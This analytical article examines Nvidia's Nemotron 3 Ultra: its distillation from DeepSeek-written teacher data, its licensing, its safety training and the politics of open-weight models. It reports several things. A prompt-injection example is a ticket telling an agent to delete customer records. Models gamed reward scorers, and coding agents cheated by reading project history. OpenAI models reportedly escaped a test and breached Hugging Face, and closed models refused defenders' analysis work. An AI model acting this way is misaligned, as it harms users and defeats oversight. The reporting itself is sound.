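DeepSeek's newest model influenced Ultra less directly. Nvidia trained more than ten specialist teacher models, for subjects such as software, search and reasoning, and used them to improve the general model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The general model, or student, generates its own answer, and the relevant teacher scores each token as log *p*(teacher) − log *p*(student). The score is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student did.

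Nvidia made the reasoning teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the student, Ultra, on 40 billion tokens, more than 90% of them written by DeepSeek-V4 models. The teacher scored 88.5 on the science test GPQA, against 89.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But Ultra gained little of the teacher's ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Ultra rose from 25.6 to 26.7, while the teacher scored 32.1. Ultra improved more on the agent test Terminal-Bench 2.0, rising from 44.5 to 54.0 and passing its teacher's 50.0.

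Nvidia's explanation is that a teacher can only grade what the student writes, so it has nothing useful to reward if the student almost never tries the line of reasoning a hard question needs. That seems plausible, and suggests that DeepSeek's newest model helped Ultra less than the amount of data would imply.

Readers can trace all of this through the documentation, though not perfectly. Nvidia attributes one set of maths solutions in the model card to "Nemotron 5.5", a name that matches no released model. The technical report attributes what looks like the same data to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

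Nvidia also found that some teacher models, which it does not name, occasionally took the side of "specific political entities" or promoted "nationalistic narratives". It removed such examples by searching for keywords and text patterns, which can catch slogans but would miss answers slanted by omission.

### From Nvidia's licence to OpenMDW

The new models contained none of Llama's parameters, so Meta's licence did not apply to them. Developers were no longer bound by its naming rule, its limit on very large companies or its list of forbidden uses. This probably helped them more than any later change in Nvidia's own terms.

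Nvidia introduced its Open Model License with Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024 and released Nemotron 3 Nano and Super under a successor, the Nemotron Open Model License. For Ultra, it switched to OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive Linux Foundation licence for AI models. OpenMDW allows commercial use and places no restrictions on what users do with a model's output.

Nvidia's earlier licence already allowed commercial use and claimed no ownership of output, so users gained less than the change of name suggests. The main benefit is that an outside body wrote the new terms, and a company's lawyers can approve them once for every model that uses them. The earlier licence also barred users from removing a guardrail without adding a similar one, which Nvidia now only advises against.

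The switch did not cover Nano and Super, which kept their old licence, or the pretraining data, which kept its restrictive agreement. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a model that screens text and images for harmful content, is a modified version of Google's Gemma and also carries Google's terms. In its fact sheet, Nvidia advises against calling the models "open source", because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, has not approved either licence. Nvidia also acknowledges there that the product page calls them "truly open source".

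### Safety training and what it leaves untested

Nvidia trained Ultra on about 135,000 examples of safe responses, a third of them in English and the rest translated into six other languages. One of the specialist teachers dealt with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a support ticket with a line telling the agent to delete customer records. Nvidia had Nemotron 3 Super write such attacks and revise them until Nemotron 3 Nano followed the hidden instructions. It then trained the teacher to finish the user's task without following them. Super's attacks only had to work on Nano, which is much smaller than Ultra, so a person attacking Ultra may well find tricks that Super did not need.

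*Nemotron 3 Ultra* also reports that larger models increasingly exploited flaws in the model that scored their chat answers. Using a scoring model that reasons before it judges reduced this, but "substantial failure cases still remain", and Nvidia built a larger scoring model from Ultra. In the coding tasks, an agent could cheat by finding the official fix in the project's later history, so Nvidia deleted that history and blocked the agent from downloading it again.

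Nvidia has published few safety test results for Ultra. In the model card, it warns that training Ultra to follow instructions made it "more susceptible to prompt injection and jailbreaking", and that an attack could let someone run their own code on the user's systems. It gives no scores for resistance to prompt injection or jailbreaking. It names BBQ, a test of social bias, but gives no result, and it reports no tests of whether Ultra could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

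The card also doesn't cover modified versions, which is a serious gap for an open-weight model. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, or run it without the separate safety filter that Nvidia recommends, and Nvidia can't recall the copies. Scores for the original model would therefore be a poor guide to the worst that people could do with it. Testers would learn more by removing the refusals, training the model further for a dangerous task and measuring what it can then do.

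Nvidia has also released safety resources for developers. The Nemotron Agentic Safety Dataset, from December 2025, contains records of agents at work for use in testing. In December 2026 the company announced Model Risk Bench, a framework for businesses to assess a model's risks, with contributions from Microsoft and others. These resources can help careful companies, but they don't prevent someone who wants an unsafe model from getting one.

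### Rivals and users

Scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index are comparable only within one version of the index. Nemotron 3 Nano scored 52 on version 3.0, while Super, about four times as large, scored 37 in March 2026. Super's lower score almost certainly reflects a harder version of the index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 33 at the time, and several Chinese models scored higher than Super.

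Ultra did not change that order. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Ultra first among American open-weight models, but below DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. In Nvidia's own figures, Ultra also trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 87.0 to 89.1 on GPQA and 26.7 to 34.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. Ultra was still a large improvement on Llama Nemotron Ultra, which had scored 76.0 on GPQA-Diamond a year earlier.

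The standing of the 3.5 models in autumn 2026 is less clear. NVIDIA (2026) emphasised Super VL's speed, reporting over 600 tokens per second on the agent tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, five times as fast as the rival open-weight model Inkling Small. According to Dotson, Nvidia said Super VL was comparable to its largest reasoning models at a fifth of the size. If that is right, Super VL was roughly as capable as Ultra, which was already behind the best Chinese models when it came out.

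An agent may call a model thousands of times in one job, and most of those calls are simple. Nvidia suggests using a strong model to plan and a cheap, fast one for the routine steps. This makes speed and price more important than a few more points on a test, so Nvidia's argument for its models doesn't depend on leading the rankings.

It is hard to tell how many people have accepted this argument. In April 2026 Nvidia claimed over 50 million Nemotron downloads in the past year, or about 4 million a month. By August it was reporting around 19 million in 30 days, based on counters at Hugging Face, the website where most developers get open-weight models. Use may have grown quickly, but the two figures may not count the same things. Automated systems can also download the same model many times, and people who download a model may never use it.

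Nvidia also reported that its own hosted service, which is free to try, handled 65 million calls to Super and 52 million to Ultra in 30 days. If an agent makes a thousand calls per job, the calls to Ultra amount to only about 52,000 jobs. Nvidia names some companies that use the models, such as CrowdStrike, which uses them to find security weaknesses, but says only that others "are integrating" or "are exploring" them. None of these figures is an independent measure of how much work the models do.

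## How Nvidia became an American champion of open models, and why

In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* on 28 May 2025, finance chief Colette Kress described Llama Nemotron as a product for businesses and cited its accuracy and speed. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia said its latest open models would "advance U.S. technology leadership across virtually every domain". Nvidia adopted this patriotic language gradually and has used it mainly when addressing Washington.

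### From American chips to American models

When Huang talked about American leadership on the May call, he meant leadership in chips. He counted DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen among the best open-source models, and said America wins when such models run "best on American infrastructure". Seven weeks earlier, the US government had restricted exports of the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. By Huang's argument, a popular Chinese model helped America as long as it ran on Nvidia's chips, which was also a reason to let Nvidia sell its chips in China.

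The Trump administration wanted American open models too. "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values," it wrote in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, as FedScoop reported. It said open models had "geostrategic" value because they could become global standards in parts of business and academic research. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

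Nvidia was already building its own models before the plan. It had released Nemotron-H four months earlier, and Nemotron Nano 2 followed less than four weeks after the plan, too soon for Nvidia to have trained it in response. But the plan gave Nvidia a political argument for this work. At the company's GTC conference in Washington that October, Catanzaro wrote in *NVIDIA Launches Open Models and Data to Accelerate AI Innovation* that Nvidia was contributing to an open ecosystem that "fuels U.S. innovation".

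By then, China had overtaken the United States in downloads of open models, according to a report by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited by Fortune (2025). In November, Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". He softened this the same day, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025).

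Huang gave a fuller account on 3 December at CSIS, a Washington think tank, in *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He divided AI into energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He put America generations ahead in chips and about six months ahead in the most capable models, but said China was "way ahead on open source". He argued that this mattered because start-ups and university researchers depend on software and models they can use freely. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Nano twelve days later.

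### French, German and Indian partners

Nvidia (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March, with eight member companies. Five are American: Cursor, LangChain, Perplexity, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. The others are Mistral AI from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany and Sarvam from India.

Mistral has the largest role. The two companies agreed to jointly develop a base model, train it on Nvidia's DGX Cloud service and use it as the foundation of Nemotron 4. The other members are to help with later training. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, offered tests and data on what programmers need, and Sarvam works on speech and local languages. Nvidia wrote both that members "will contribute" data, tests and expertise and that they "may", so it is unclear how much each has committed.

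At the launch, Huang promised AI "shaped with the world and built for the world". Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, was the only person in the announcement to mention America, calling openness and collaboration "deeply American values".

Nvidia made a different appeal to Europe that October. In *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, Nvidia vice-president Kari Briski (2026) promoted models that organisations could adapt with local data and run on infrastructure they control. Briski named Mistral, Black Forest Labs and H-Company as the coalition's European partners. Nvidia had also promoted Nemotron in Japan, alongside a national AI infrastructure project with the Japanese government. Six weeks after Briski's post, Nvidia was back in Washington, promising to advance American leadership with models built by a coalition it called "global".

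These promises are partly compatible. A European company that downloads a model gains some independence, because it can keep using the model whatever Nvidia or the American government later decides. But it still needs chips, and Washington can restrict those abruptly, as in 2025, when it gave Nvidia no grace period to sell its remaining H20s. Huang counts European adoption as American leadership if the models run on American chips. A European government could reasonably decide that relying on those chips is not the sovereignty it wanted.

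### The open letter of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Moonshot said it would soon publish the weights. Shares in Nvidia and other chip companies fell, as they had after R1, and Huang responded much as he had then. "Free AI should be great for chips," he said in an interview on 21 July, reported in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). He called the Chinese models "excellent" and said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them.

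Some officials wanted to punish Moonshot. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was examining Chinese models for stolen American technology and might impose sanctions. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to build Kimi K3 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*).

Three days after the interview, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Palantir signed it, as did two non-American companies, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. The signatories argued that open-weight models let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training it themselves, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They asked the government to widen access to computing and shared datasets, and to avoid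 "premature restrictions on open models".

Fortune (2026) observed that the letter did not mention China or Moonshot, but the programmer Simon Willison thought its purpose was clear. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) wrote that Microsoft had shepherded the letter and that it was meant to discourage the government from banning or limiting open-weight models. The timing supports this reading, since Tom's Hardware reported that Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models.

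The signatories also defended distillation as a normal technique and asked for narrow laws against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Nvidia had a direct interest in this, because DeepSeek's and other Chinese models had generated much of the fine-tuning data for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A ban on Chinese models or a broad rule against distillation could have made the next Nemotron worse.

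Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists Amazon and AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic did not sign.

### What Nvidia says it gains

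Catanzaro gave Interconnects two reasons for building Nemotron, putting chip design first and the growth of Nvidia's market second.

Nvidia has to decide well in advance which calculations its next chips should do fastest. That depends on how developers will build models, including how many bits they use for each number and whether they use mixture-of-experts designs. It also depends on their use of sparsity, which saves work by skipping zeros. Nvidia's chips have supported sparsity since the Ampere generation of 2020, but Catanzaro thinks developers use it too little, and Nvidia wants to know how to change that. Nvidia can learn only so much by asking customers, because such findings are expensive and companies keep them secret. It therefore runs its own experiments, which Catanzaro considers essential to the company's survival and describes as "a business decision" rather than charity.

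Briski had given a similar reason in October 2025. *Why Nvidia Is Building Its Own LLMs* (Kantrowitz, 2025) quotes her as saying that training and running models also helps Nvidia design storage and networking. She said Nvidia was not competing with the leading AI developers, many of which are its customers: "We are not going for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can).

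The models support this explanation. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra in a four-bit format and gave them a mixture-of-experts design, two of the choices that Catanzaro said affect its chips. But chip design explains only why Nvidia trains models, not why it releases them, since it could learn much the same from models it kept private.

Market growth better explains why Nvidia gives its models away. In Kantrowitz's account, a company that gets a free model working may run more of its business on it and rent more computing from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Oracle, which then needs more of Nvidia's chips. Market growth also explains why Nvidia publishes training data and methods. A company that sells access to its model may lose customers if a rival copies its methods, but Nvidia can profit from the rival's training as well.

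Catanzaro compared Nemotron with CUDA, the software that developers use to program Nvidia's chips. In 2006, Nvidia's chief scientist visited the University of California, Berkeley, where Catanzaro was a graduate student, and encouraged people there to try CUDA. Catanzaro spent about 15 minutes rewriting part of a machine-learning program, which then ran about 200 times as fast as his version for an ordinary processor. Other researchers later used Nvidia's chips to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012. Nvidia did not plan AlexNet but made a great deal of money from the boom. Catanzaro wants Nemotron to help a future student make a similar discovery.

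He also said that Nvidia had been "a little gun-shy" about openness and had begun to see more benefit in it during 2025. DeepSeek's success may have contributed to that change, but it did not start the project, which Kantrowitz dates to 2021.

### What others infer

The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* interprets Nvidia's investment as a response to Chinese open models and a way to keep developers on its hardware. It also presents Nvidia as filling a gap that Meta and other American companies had left. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Catanzaro for Interconnects, said Mark Zuckerberg had changed his mind about open models and that Meta's vision for them "kind of faded".

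Meta's retreat made Nemotron more useful to Nvidia and others. Nvidia had built its 2025 reasoning models on Llama and could not keep doing so if Meta stopped releasing good models. But Nemotron-H came out before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so Nvidia had started on an alternative while Meta was still publishing its main models.

Nvidia may also back open models as protection against AI developers that do not need its chips. Google trains its models on chips it designs itself. In its November *Form 8-K* (2025), Nvidia said Anthropic would use Nvidia infrastructure "for the first time", which suggests that Anthropic had grown with little help from Nvidia. If a few such companies supplied most of the world's AI, they could buy fewer of Nvidia's chips or bargain for lower prices. Open models spread the work among thousands of businesses that will never design a chip. Nvidia has not given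 this as a reason, but people there have very likely considered it.

Chinese models could cause a similar problem if they moved to Chinese chips. Huang told CSIS that China would build its own complete set of chips, software and models and export it as quickly as possible. If the most popular open models ran best on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's largest Chinese rival, customers outside China would have a reason to buy those chips. Nvidia can reduce that risk by offering a good open model tuned for its own hardware.

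Huang opposed a ban on Kimi K3, a stronger rival to Nvidia's own models. A company that mainly wanted to win the contest between models would have welcomed the ban. His position makes sense if Nvidia mainly wants people to use more AI on its chips. Nvidia's need for Chinese models as teachers could also explain it, though that interest is small compared with chip sales.

### The $26 billion figure

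The Decoder reported that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open models over five years, citing a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It added that Nvidia executives had confirmed the plans to Wired.

The number seems to come from Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to October 2025. In the Form 8-K, Kress listed $26.0 billion of "multi-year cloud service agreements" to support Nvidia's research and development and DGX Cloud, its computing service for customers. She did not mention open models or a five-year period. The total had been $12.6 billion three months earlier, and an increase that large looks more like new contracts with cloud companies than a budget for Nemotron.

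Some of the money probably pays for Nemotron, because Nvidia trains the models on DGX Cloud, but the filing doesn't give enough detail to work out how much. The executives may have been confirming a separate plan, which Nvidia could easily afford. Spending $26 billion over five years would average $5.2 billion a year, and the company made a profit of $31.9 billion in that one quarter. In that case, though, the claim would rest on what the executives told Wired, not on the filing. The number of people involved is a firmer measure of Nvidia's commitment, and Interconnects puts it at more than 500 technical staff.

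### Dependence on Nvidia's hardware

Critics can fairly object that Nvidia offers independence from model suppliers in order to strengthen its own position as a chip supplier. CUDA is free, but it is made for Nvidia's chips, and developers who have spent years writing CUDA programs find it hard to leave. Lambert said in the interview that Nvidia gains a great advantage over AMD when researchers do most of their work on Nvidia GPUs. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia welcomed competition and was not trying to prevent it, but was "very self-interested" in staying close to researchers.

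The models create less dependence on Nvidia than CUDA does. Ultra's licence doesn't require Nvidia hardware, and anyone can convert the weights to run on other chips. AMD's signature on the open letter also suggests that it expects to sell chips for open models. But the four-bit format suits Nvidia's newest chips best, so a user who switches may need more memory or get slower answers. The software around the models creates more dependence, because Nvidia tunes its training and inference tools for its own products. A business that builds on all of these tools can't leave as easily as one that adopts only the weights.

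### Selling chips to China

Nvidia is an awkward American champion of open models because it wants to sell chips in China. Lichtenberg points out that Huang's praise of Chinese models put him closer to Beijing's position than to that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had warned Washington about those models. A week before the open letter, President Xi Jinping had presented China as a champion of openness at a conference in Shanghai.

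In April 2025, the House select committee on China asked Nvidia about its sales in Asia while investigating how DeepSeek had obtained its chips. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said in January 2026 that Nvidia's records showed its staff helping DeepSeek train models more efficiently, though he accepted that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner at the time. Huang had recommended such work on the May 2025 call, when he said American leadership meant "supporting collaboration with top developers globally, including in China".

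Huang's case for selling chips to China is that it will build AI with or without them, and that keeping Nvidia out gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. He told CSIS that China's chip industry was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20% to 30%. Those figures are a reason for concern, but they don't show that export controls caused the growth, and an industry can double easily when it starts small. In the same conversation, Huang said that America was generations ahead in chips. If so, chips are America's clearest lead, and selling them would help Chinese developers improve the models in which he says China already leads. The real disagreement is whether the controls slow those developers more than they help Huawei, and Huang, who values the Chinese market at $50 billion, has a large financial interest in the answer.

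Huang has better answers to two narrower worries. He told Axios that a downloaded Chinese model does not give Beijing a "backdoor", because companies can run it in a closed environment and control what it can reach. Isolating the model this way greatly reduces the risk of leaking data, though it would not reveal subtle bias in the model's answers. On distillation, he said the government should punish companies that break contracts or violate privacy, but leave the models alone.

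### Weights that nobody can recall

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they improve, because developers can't revoke or update them after release. CyberScoop reports that security experts warn widely available AI tools will help low-level criminals who previously lacked the skill for serious attacks. Users can also adapt a downloaded model to make sexual deepfakes. Nvidia and the letter's other signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

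They reply that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. On 27 July, three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Defenders had needed open models earlier that month, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Closed commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the records of the attack, Axios reports, so its staff used open models on their own machines.

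The incident shows that keeping weights private does not prevent harm, and that defenders can lose time when a supplier's safeguards block them. But a closed developer could also help defenders without releasing weights, by giving verified ones a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos. Huang wants Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone as a service. Anthropic could then still block an abusive customer, which Nvidia can't do once someone has downloaded Nemotron.

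The signatories' comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it sounds. When a volunteer finds a flaw in a program, its developers can publish a repair, and most users want to install it. A criminal who has a model without safeguards has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Defence is easier in some fields than in others. A company can use AI to find and fix holes in its network, but there is no equivalent fix for the victim of a deepfake.

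Nvidia's best defence of its Nemotron releases so far is that stronger Chinese models were already available to download, so withholding Ultra would have denied criminals very little. Huang made a similar point about Mythos, saying "open models are available anyhow". This argument weakens as Nvidia nears its goal. If a future Nemotron becomes the world's most capable open model, Nvidia will be giving people abilities they could not have downloaded elsewhere.
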